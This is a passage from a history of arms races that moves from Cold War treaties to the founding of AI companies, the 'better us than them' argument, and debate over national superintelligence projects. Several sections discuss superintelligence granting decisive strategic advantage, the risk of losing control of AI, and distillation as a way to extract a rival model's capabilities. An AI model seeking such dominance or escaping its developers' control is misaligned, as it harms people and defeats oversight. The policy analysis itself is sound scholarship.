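The ABM Treaty addressed an unusual security dilemma, because the threat came from missile defences, which seem harmless. A country that could stop a retaliatory strike could attack first and survive, so its rival would build more missiles to overwhelm the defence. When McNamara explained this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin objected that defences save lives and that the immoral weapons were the offensive ones. Soviet officials came to accept the American argument over the next few years.

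In the memorial essay *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023) suggests the control of missile defences as an excellent example of great-power consensus. He cites the political scientist Emanuel Adler, who gave much of the credit to arms-control experts who persuaded first Washington and then Moscow.

Circumstances helped the experts. The two missile forces were close enough in size that neither country could destroy the other's in a surprise attack. Missile defences were expensive and unreliable, and the American system survived a Senate vote in 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie. Satellites could detect the launchers and large radars that a nationwide defence would need, and the radars took years to build. In 1983, American satellites detected a radar in Siberia that violated the treaty, and the Soviet government admitted the violation six years later.

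The agreement on offensive missiles achieved much less. It limited launchers, which satellites could count, but not the warheads on each missile. The United States had just begun to deploy missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, and it did not want to bargain away its lead. The Soviet Union deployed its own a few years later. Outside estimates put the Soviet stockpile at about 12,000 warheads in 1970 and 30,000 in 1980. Henry Kissinger, who had run the American side of the negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with multiple-warhead missiles.

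The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years. The United States left it in 2002, when Russia was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been and Washington was more worried about missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran. This is some evidence that rough parity had helped keep the treaty in force.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and confine itself to defensive research. He asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. His officials had concluded that germs were slow and unpredictable as weapons, could spread to friendly troops and civilians, and added little to a nuclear arsenal. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from further American work how to kill cheaply on a large scale. Nixon told a speechwriter that the United States would reply with nuclear weapons if anyone used germs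 against it.

Most of the General Advisory Committee had made a similar case against the hydrogen bomb twenty years earlier, but Truman rejected it. One likely reason for the difference is that few in the American armed forces wanted biological weapons, whereas the hydrogen bomb had powerful supporters.

The renunciation helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Global Governance Forum (2024) describes as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

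The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. From about 1973 it built a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that employed tens of thousands of people and turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Some of the programme's scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

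Belfield doubts that the treaty should count as a success, because the Soviet programme was the largest ever and the only one with a capacity approaching that of nuclear weapons. He is right if success means that both rivals held back. But American restraint never depended on Soviet restraint, and the United States did not restart its own programme when it began to suspect the Soviet one. The Americans thought they lost little by holding back alone. Soviet leaders evidently thought they could gain from cheating, and nobody could check whether they were doing so.

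### The war scare of 1983

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that the United States was preparing a surprise attack. From 1981 the KGB had its officers abroad look for signs of one, such as lights burning late in Western defence ministries. In March 1983 President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and, two weeks later, announced research into a shield against missiles. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people. Later that month a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm.

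In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for launching nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. An American air force intelligence officer in Germany, Leonard Perroots, noticed the activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response. His advice may have prevented further escalation.

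Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. A 1990 American review concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. Sceptical historians point out that the alert was limited and that senior Soviet leaders carried on as normal during the exercise.

Reagan was frightened as well. In October he watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". About 100 million Americans saw it the following month. That autumn the Pentagon also briefed him on its plans for nuclear war. On 18 November he wrote that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended it. He had recognised the other side's fear, which Jervis thought leaders in a security dilemma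 usually fail to do. In January 1984 Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about the two countries' common interest in avoiding war.

The change began before the scare, though the scare may have hastened it. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and his Secretary of State, George Shultz, had brought the Soviet ambassador to see him in February 1983, nine months before Able Archer. Reagan's fear also led him to want the missile shield, because he hated relying on the threat of retaliation, and the shield alarmed Moscow more than almost anything else he did.

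A treaty took another four years. The Soviet delegation walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983, when new American missiles arrived in Europe. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, wanted to spend less on the military, and the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident showed him what radiation could do even without a war. At a summit in Reykjavik that October, he and Reagan came close to agreeing to abolish their ballistic missiles, but the talks broke down because Gorbachev insisted on confining work on the shield to the laboratory.

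Gorbachev dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles in February 1987. Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, had been arguing that the shield would never work well enough to matter. Once Soviet leaders stopped seeing the shield as a possible decisive advantage, they could make a deal about other weapons. The treaty of 8 December 1987 required both sides to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692, more than two thirds of them Soviet. Each side also sent inspectors to the other's bases and factories, which Khrushchev had refused to allow even once.

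Reagan's fear probably made him a willing partner, and a president without that fear might have dismissed Gorbachev's offers as a trick. But his fear produced no agreement until the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted one and would let foreigners inspect Soviet military bases.

### Why great powers put the nation first

Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others developed in the 1990s, tries to explain why some dangers justify emergency measures while equally deadly ones do not. In this theory, a danger becomes a security matter when someone with authority says it threatens the survival of something people value, usually the nation, and the audience agrees. Macrosecuritisation means treating a danger as a threat to all of humanity.

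In his dissertation, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears studied why macrosecuritisation so often fails. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a tribute on the Effective Altruism Forum, reprints the abstract. Sears counted a case as a failure when people with a credible claim to be heard warned of a threat to humanity and proposed a way out, but states did not do enough. Because no world government can act for humanity, he argued, the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. In each country, people who describe the danger as a threat to everyone compete with those who describe it as a matter of national survival. If the second group wins, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the danger.

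Sears thought that which description prevailed depended on how stable the distribution of power was, how powerful the domestic groups on each side were and what they stood to gain, and what political leaders believed about threats. He examined three cases in depth: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. Belfield lists nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter (the predicted cooling of the planet by smoke from burning cities) among the dangers on which Sears thought the great powers had reached agreement. Sears thought they had not agreed on climate change, the abolition of nuclear weapons or AI.

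Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) dispute even the successes, concluding in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Treaties that limited testing or the spread of nuclear weapons qualify if great powers only had to act together, but not if they had to remove the danger.

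A more serious problem is that much of the restraint of the Cold War rested on national interest. Kennedy defended the test ban on television as "safer by far for the United States than an unlimited nuclear arms race". Nixon gave up germ weapons because his advisers thought America was better off without them. Leaders in these cases had concluded that restraint served both the nation and humanity, so they did not have to put humanity first. Sears was probably right that a story about national survival usually leads to a race, but it need not when leaders think racing will make the nation less safe.

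Matthew Rendall, a political scientist at the University of Nottingham, develops Sears's argument in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). He asks how a technology that could destroy civilisation is adopted and why it then stays. In his summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, he gives two reasons in the case of the bomb.

Timing is one factor. When scientists invented nuclear weapons, people disagreed about whether they endangered everyone. Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, countries had built armed forces, alliances and foreign policies around the weapons, which made them hard to give up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what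 it will do.

The other reason is that many people believe nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, though far worse. In any given year the risk may look worth taking, so each government leaves the problem to the next. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) calls deterrence a "front-loaded good", because the generations closest to us get most of the benefit while later ones bear much of the risk. In surveys, many Americans and Russians say a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few name it among their country's biggest problems.

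The treaties fit this account well, since they all came after both countries had large arsenals and none threatened either side's ability to retaliate. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* describes deterrence and arms control as deeply embedded together in superpower relations by the end of the Cold War. The agreements made deterrence less dangerous, which may have made it easier to accept.

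Rendall thinks the same could happen with AI. He suspects that controlling superintelligence may be a long, messy process that can fail later, whereas many people expect the danger to pass once researchers have learned to control it. Companies and governments may keep taking new steps if each one seems profitable and only slightly risky. However, his argument about deterrence does not fully apply to AI, because nuclear weapons can sit unused for decades, while companies build AI to use it.

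### The nuclear-age cases compared

The table covers nine episodes from the two previous chapters of this history and the one above, which is far too few to separate the effects of five conditions. The episodes are also connected. Eight of them involve the same two countries, and the earlier ones affected the later ones, since leaders remembered Cuba and relied on satellites that the Sputnik alarm had helped to pay for. Many of the table's entries are also matters of judgement.

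| Episode | Result | Harm to both sides? | Lead thought decisive? | Near parity? | Compliance checkable? | Leaders had come close to disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a German bomb, 1939–45 | Crash programme | No | Yes | Unknown at the time | No | No |
| Plans for international control, 1945–46 | Race | Only in forecasts | Yes | No | Not without opening the Soviet Union | No |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Race | In prospect | Disputed | No | Tests probably, research no | No |
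| Sputnik and the missile gap, 1957–61 | Build-up | Yes | Many feared so | No, though many thought the Soviets ahead | Not until satellites | No |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Nearly three years of restraint | Yes, through fallout | No | No | In part | No |
| Cuba and the test ban, 1962–63 | Limited restraint | Yes | Not for atmospheric tests | No | Yes | Yes |
| ABM Treaty and missile freeze, 1972 | Limited restraint | Yes | No | Yes | Launchers yes, warheads no | Not recently |
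| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | American restraint, Soviet cheating | Probably | Not in Washington | Yes, in nuclear arms | No | No |
| War scare and missile treaty, 1983–87 | One class of missile destroyed | Yes | Soviet fear of the shield faded | Yes | Yes, with inspectors | Yes, though how close is disputed |

A close call preceded only two of the five episodes of restraint, and the moratorium and the test ban both came when the United States was far ahead. The outcomes line up best with whether influential people believed that a lead would be decisive. They did in all four episodes that ended in a race or a build-up, and the belief was absent or fading wherever both sides held back. The earlier race helped weaken that belief, because by the 1960s each country had enough bombs to survive falling behind in any one kind of weapon. Neither country had that reassurance when the first bombs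 were being built.

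## Did warnings about AI help create the companies that race to build it?

Private companies began the race for AGI, whereas governments ran the nuclear race from the start. Several founders of these companies had publicly warned that advanced AI might wipe out humanity, so some critics blame the warnings for the race. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman framed this as a compliment to needle an opponent, but documents support some of what he wrote.

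### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few investors took AGI seriously. Peter Thiel, one of the few who did, funded an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted. According to LittleSis, a database about powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel there and won his backing. Hagey (2025) writes in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky also inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders.

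In a 2011 interview with LessWrong, Legg ranked AI as the greatest danger of the century, according to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. Shortly before DeepMind began, he had suggested online that a parent organisation could back several promising AGI teams. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background, then concentrate on safety once a team was making serious progress. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype and later invested in DeepMind, thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer, according to CSER's *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*. His fund ended up owning about 1% of the company.

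This is evidence that people who worried about AI helped DeepMind get started, but it doesn't show that fear was the reason. Yudkowsky had at first wanted to hasten superhuman AI, as Hagey notes, so his conference attracted enthusiasts too. Thiel liked DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else believed in it. He stopped investing by late 2012, when it had become too expensive and too mainstream for him, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company. DeepMind was short of money and sold itself to Google in 2014, and the sale gave other people a new reason for alarm.

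### OpenAI

Fear played a larger part in the founding of OpenAI. Elon Musk's later lawsuit against the company made public the emails its founders had exchanged. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes how they became exhibits at the trial, and the LessWrong post *OpenAI email archives* compiles many of them.

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up fund Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would give the technology to the world through a non-profit. In June he described the mission as creating the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He also planned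 a letter about regulation but advised waiting to release it until the laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed to everything.

Altman had a reason to put it this way. Musk had publicly compared AI to summoning a demon, and Altman wanted his money. The emails are therefore better evidence of Musk's motives than of Altman's. Musk has said that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously enough. One LessWrong commenter doubted this explanation, guessing that someone like Musk would have found fault with whoever was ahead.

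OpenAI was competing before it had built anything. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day in December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to his recruits. OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 each. The following February Musk wrote that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. The Air Force's missile analysts had followed the same rule in the 1950s. Musk also told colleagues that they would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

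The founders soon feared one another as well. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman warned Musk that his proposed role could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk then argued that OpenAI could become a counterweight to Google only by merging with Tesla, his car company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). He left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he registered a new AI company, xAI, and signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs.

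### Anthropic

Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI after disagreements about safety and commercial pressure, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that a company that cares about safety has to build the most advanced models so that researchers have access to them. On this view, the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models.

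In its essay, Anthropic acknowledged a "difficult trade-off", because research meant to make AI safer might speed up the release of dangerous systems. It said it generally did not publish work on making models more capable. But the researcher Andy Matuschak, in his notes on the essay, found no discussion of the incentives Anthropic's founders, funders and staff would have to speed up AI development, or of how the company's actions would affect other laboratories.

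### "Better us than them"

Altman's email and Anthropic's essay rest on much the same argument. Somebody will build AGI whatever any one group does, and it would be better if careful people built it. They can shape the outcome only if their own systems are among the most advanced, so they have to compete.

Even if somebody was bound to build AGI, the date was not fixed, and timing matters if safety research is behind. DeepMind underestimated the value of making models larger around 2019, and Google's executives held back from spending heavily on language models even after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. The people who later founded Anthropic did a great deal to change this. Several of them worked out "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves as its makers add data and computing power, and their team led the training of GPT-3. In 2023 they argued that rapid progress, which their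 own work had helped produce, was likely to continue.

The belief that careful people should build AGI becomes a problem when every group thinks it is the careful one. Musk distrusted Page and Hassabis, Sutskever and Brockman distrusted Musk, and Amodei's group left Altman. Musk and Amodei each acted on that distrust by starting another competitor. Amodei conceded part of the problem in a January 2026 essay, excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), in which he listed AI companies among the dangers of AI and called it "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to do so. It is also unclear whether care is enough. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who announced in late 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, wrote that neither it nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

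Competing at the frontier can also weaken the caution that was supposed to justify being there. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it could first guarantee adequate safety measures. It dropped the promise in February 2026, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was material. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The research organisation GovAI largely accepted this reasoning and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard. But if every company adopted the new rule, the leader would have to decide whether to pause knowing that the company in second place would not.

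In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the same reasoning. Anthropic told investors that it would not slow frontier AI development on its own, and that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

As a rough calculation, suppose the existing leader would build AGI with a 30% risk of catastrophe and a more careful newcomer with a 20% risk. If the newcomer has a one in four chance of getting there first, its entry lowers the overall risk to 27.5%. That benefit disappears if the extra competition makes both companies hurry enough to add 2.5 percentage points to each company's risk. In the Armstrong model, extra competitors can raise the risk by far more than that. However, the calculation leaves out any safety research the newcomer might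 share with its rivals, which could lower the risk whichever company wins.

### What each newcomer did to the others' pace

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. This restraint by a company with a product to sell may have delayed the commercial race by some months. Any delay ended when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

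Hassabis responded "This is war" and said that OpenAI had parked its tanks in his front yard, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026). Google's management declared a "code red" in December and announced a chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. In April Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its research group in California. Mallaby thinks the merger worked largely because Hassabis brought in DeepMind's "strike teams", which suspend open-ended research and put everyone to work on a single goal. OpenAI's founders had intended it as a counterweight to Google, but it led Google to move faster. Anthropic, meanwhile, had begun to deploy Claude by March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

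The effect of Anthropic's own releases is harder to see. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024 and advertised it as the best model available, contributors to the forum discussion *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* disagreed about whether it had betrayed people's trust. One argued that slightly better scores on a few tests, a year after OpenAI's GPT-4, could hardly speed up the race. Another replied that people's belief that Anthropic was ahead mattered more than its actual lead.

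### Would the race have happened anyway?

Nobody can know how AI would have developed in the 2010s without the alarmed founders, but there were strong commercial reasons to build these systems. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and by 2021 Google had a capable chatbot that it had not released. Meta released a language model for scientists two weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew its public demo within days. Money was available too. Tallinn, who also invested in Anthropic, has argued that its founders could easily have raised money elsewhere, though he accepts that criticism of his investments is fair.

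All this makes it likely that a race would have come anyway, but not that it would have come by 2022. Google had a profitable search business to protect and held back its chatbot until competition from a smaller company pushed it to release one. Critics guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. They cannot prove that figure, but on present evidence an effect of a year or two seems more plausible than none. Alarm about AI accounts for a good part of OpenAI's effect, since it brought the company Musk's money and many of its early recruits. It played a smaller part in the creation of DeepMind, whose founders had other reasons to build AGI.

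The worried laboratories also produced safety work that a purely commercial race might have neglected. Anthropic's researchers have studied what happens inside models and developed constitutional AI, which trains a model to criticise and revise its answers according to written principles. But useful safety methods often make products better. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg and Amodei, showed how to train AI systems using people's judgements of which behaviour was better. The method later helped turn a raw language model into ChatGPT. Anthropic still reasonably counts it as safety research because it makes models better behaved, but it also gave companies something they could sell.

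Anthropic also hoped for a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy its precautions. GovAI observed that many companies had modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's. Dubach cautions in *Two Anthropics* that the frameworks could also be similar because all the companies felt pressure from regulators. If GovAI is right about Anthropic's influence, rivals may follow it just as readily when it withdraws a promise.

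These companies have also made the danger better known. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). In the same document, it said that the returns on safety spending were unclear and that it needed a steady flow of new models to stay competitive.

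### Leaving or staying

In September 2026, the same month that the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In a statement reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Researchers had left with similar warnings before, but this time important colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

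Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, went further in an open letter on 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He rejected each company's belief that it must win because only it would use AI morally. He granted that employees had real reasons to stay, above all better access to information and resources, but he thought safety teams were not slowing the race enough. He also thought their work sometimes conflicted with their employers' wish to make the next model easier to ship. He quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as a fact and tried only to do their own part safely.

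Carlsmith had given the best case for joining Anthropic. He put the chance that this technology would destroy humanity's future in double digits and thought that Anthropic might play an important part in the disaster. He wrote that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else might build it anyway. He still expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, because a leading company can share evidence of danger, set an example in testing and support regulation. He thought that at some point it might have to drop out of the race even if others stayed in, and wished he were more confident that it would.

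Whether leaving would slow the companies depends on how many people go. Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos made no difference to the bomb, and a few resignations might only leave AI companies with less worried staff. More departures could have a larger effect, because the companies have competed for a small number of researchers ever since OpenAI's first week. Bengio wants some of those who leave to join LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, and he hopes to raise billions. He points out that LawZero has no shareholders to answer to. That was also true of OpenAI in 2015, and LawZero will face some of the same pressures if safe AI needs as much computing power as other AI.

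## Must a state get to superintelligence first?

The reasoning that led worried people to start AI companies has a national version: if somebody is bound to build superintelligence, one's own country should build it first. Since 2024 several influential Americans have argued that the United States, alone or with its allies, must win this race. Some of them want a national project, meaning a crash programme led or directed by the state and usually modelled on the Manhattan Project.

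### The case for a national project

At its strongest, the argument has six premises.

1. Once AI can do AI research, progress will speed up so much that superintelligence may follow AGI within about a year.
2. The first state to have superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A hostile rival could get there first and would use that advantage to dominate everyone else.
4. No agreement to hold back would be reliable enough to stake a country's survival on.
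5. A government can build superintelligence faster than private companies can, or at least guard it better.
6. A country with a long lead can spend part of it on making superintelligence safe.

If all six are true, a country that holds back puts itself at its rival's mercy. Holding back doesn't even reduce the risk of losing control of superintelligence, because the rival builds it anyway, perhaps with less care.

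The idea of a decisive strategic advantage comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He asked whether the leading AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world, and thought it depended mostly on how quickly AI went from human level to superintelligence. In past technology races, the runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind. A runner-up that close would have plenty of time to catch up if the step took decades, but the leader would probably finish alone if it took days or weeks. Bostrom feared that a race would make projects careless, and he preferred collaboration.

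Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought AI systems might be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and that huge numbers of copies could then make a decade of progress in a year. Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote his prediction in *The Manhattan Trap* that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He expected the US government to take charge of the work before the end of the decade, and thought it should, partly because he did not trust start-ups to keep their models from Chinese spies.

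Aschenbrenner also took the risk of losing control of AI seriously, and he used it as a reason to race. Rendall and colleagues quote his suggestion that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of that lead for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment. A project two years ahead could stop for a year and still finish first, while one two months ahead could hardly stop at all. He thought a safety treaty was fanciful. He argued that if both governments understood AI well enough to fear it, they would also understand that a few months' delay could leave them permanently behind, which would make them less likely to hold back.

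Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a gentler case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to secure its supply of advanced chips, keep them from adversaries and use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The coalition would offer countries that joined a share of AI's benefits. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the kind of position they held when the Soviet Union collapsed. Amodei did not ask for a government crash programme. His own company stood to be one of the coalition's main builders.

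The most official call came a month later from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. It wanted the government to give leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear contracts, and the Secretary of Defense to give the project a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill an order ahead of all lower-rated ones. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. The AGI recommendation set no budget or deadline and did not mention the risk of losing control of the AI.

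### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025, a year after the Commission's report. In his executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), he wrote that America was in a race for global dominance in AI and called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

The work he ordered is quite different from what the Commission had asked for. He told the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that grew out of the bomb project, to combine their supercomputers, the government's scientific data and automated laboratories on a single platform. Researchers will use it to train scientific models and build AI agents that propose and test hypotheses. The order lists fields such as biotechnology, nuclear fusion, semiconductors and critical materials, but does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

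The Genesis Mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19, according to a column on the Chinese news site Huxiu. By October the total had reached 297. The department described the latest awards as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science" in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), but they were still research grants, not an attempt to build superintelligence.

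| | The Commission's proposal | The Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | AGI | Faster scientific discovery |
| Who does the work | Mainly leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies | Mainly universities and national laboratories |
| Money | Left to Congress | About $5 billion |
| Priority | Highest defence rating | Depends on available funds |

*US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reports that several federal agencies are contributing the $5 billion. That would pay for only a fraction of one of the largest AI data centres. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has also had to deny reports that his office was diverting money from other research. The wartime project seldom had such funding problems.

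The mission's rhetoric therefore matches the Commission's call, but its goal hardly does. Private companies are still doing most of the work towards superintelligence. A future president could use the platform for a national project, though, since the order provides for large-scale model training and partnerships with AI companies. The comparison with the Manhattan Project may also spread further than the mission's details. The Huxiu column was headlined "the Manhattan of the AI age". One column is weak evidence of what Chinese officials think, but governments in a security dilemma tend to assume the worst about each other's announcements.

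### Would superintelligence be decisive?

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that a state must get to superintelligence first. In the Perry World House collection, he argues that even superintelligence would probably not free its owner from the fear of nuclear retaliation. To do that, it would have to enable either a strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or a nearly perfect defence against them.

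For a strike to work, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile missiles, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If a rival has 300 weapons and each attack on one has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If each attack has a 99.9% chance, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 74%, which still leaves a roughly one in four chance that the attacker loses a city. The defender can make this harder with decoys. Fearon credits a colleague with the idea of moving missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy forces could not hunt them.

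Fearon thinks a nearly perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that cannot get its missiles through can deliver its bombs in other ways. He points out that smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries and could bring in small nuclear devices too. A government can protect its command system from hackers by cutting it off more thoroughly from outside networks. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders, but he suspects there would then be bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

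If he is right, nuclear weapons would limit what even an enormous lead could achieve. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its bombs make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker.

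The 5% figure holds only if each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others. An AI that broke into the rival's command system might disable every weapon at once. Fearon replies that such a failure would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival recovered. A country that started to harden its forces only after another country had superintelligence might be too late, but the other country would also need time to build whatever its superintelligence had designed.

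Rendall and colleagues are less willing to assume limits on what superintelligence could do. They suggest that guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. They add that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Fearon thinks this kind of reasoning is a case against racing, because if superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow, no government could be trusted with it, and the rational course would be to destroy all work on it, everywhere.

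Even if Fearon is right, a lead could still be worth a great deal. He accepts that AI could help a country seize territory that a nuclear-armed opponent values less than its own homeland, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan. His argument may also discourage attackers more than it reassures defenders. A leader planning a disarming strike needs to be almost certain that it will work, but a leader who fears one may panic if it has even a 5% chance of working. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right.

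A lead could also fade before it became decisive. Katzke and Futerman point out that if AI improves gradually, other states can build their own and keep up, as they did in the Industrial Revolution. Fearon adds that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm has to be funded, manufactured and taught to troops, which requires thousands of people to change what they do. But in a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They have no special knowledge, though, of how quickly armies and factories adapt.

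Rivals can also shorten a lead by copying. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that much of China's apparent progress in AI rested on capabilities extracted from American models. One way to extract them is distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. Five months before the report, witnesses at a House hearing had warned that Chinese economic espionage was now targeting AI (Magnier, 2026).

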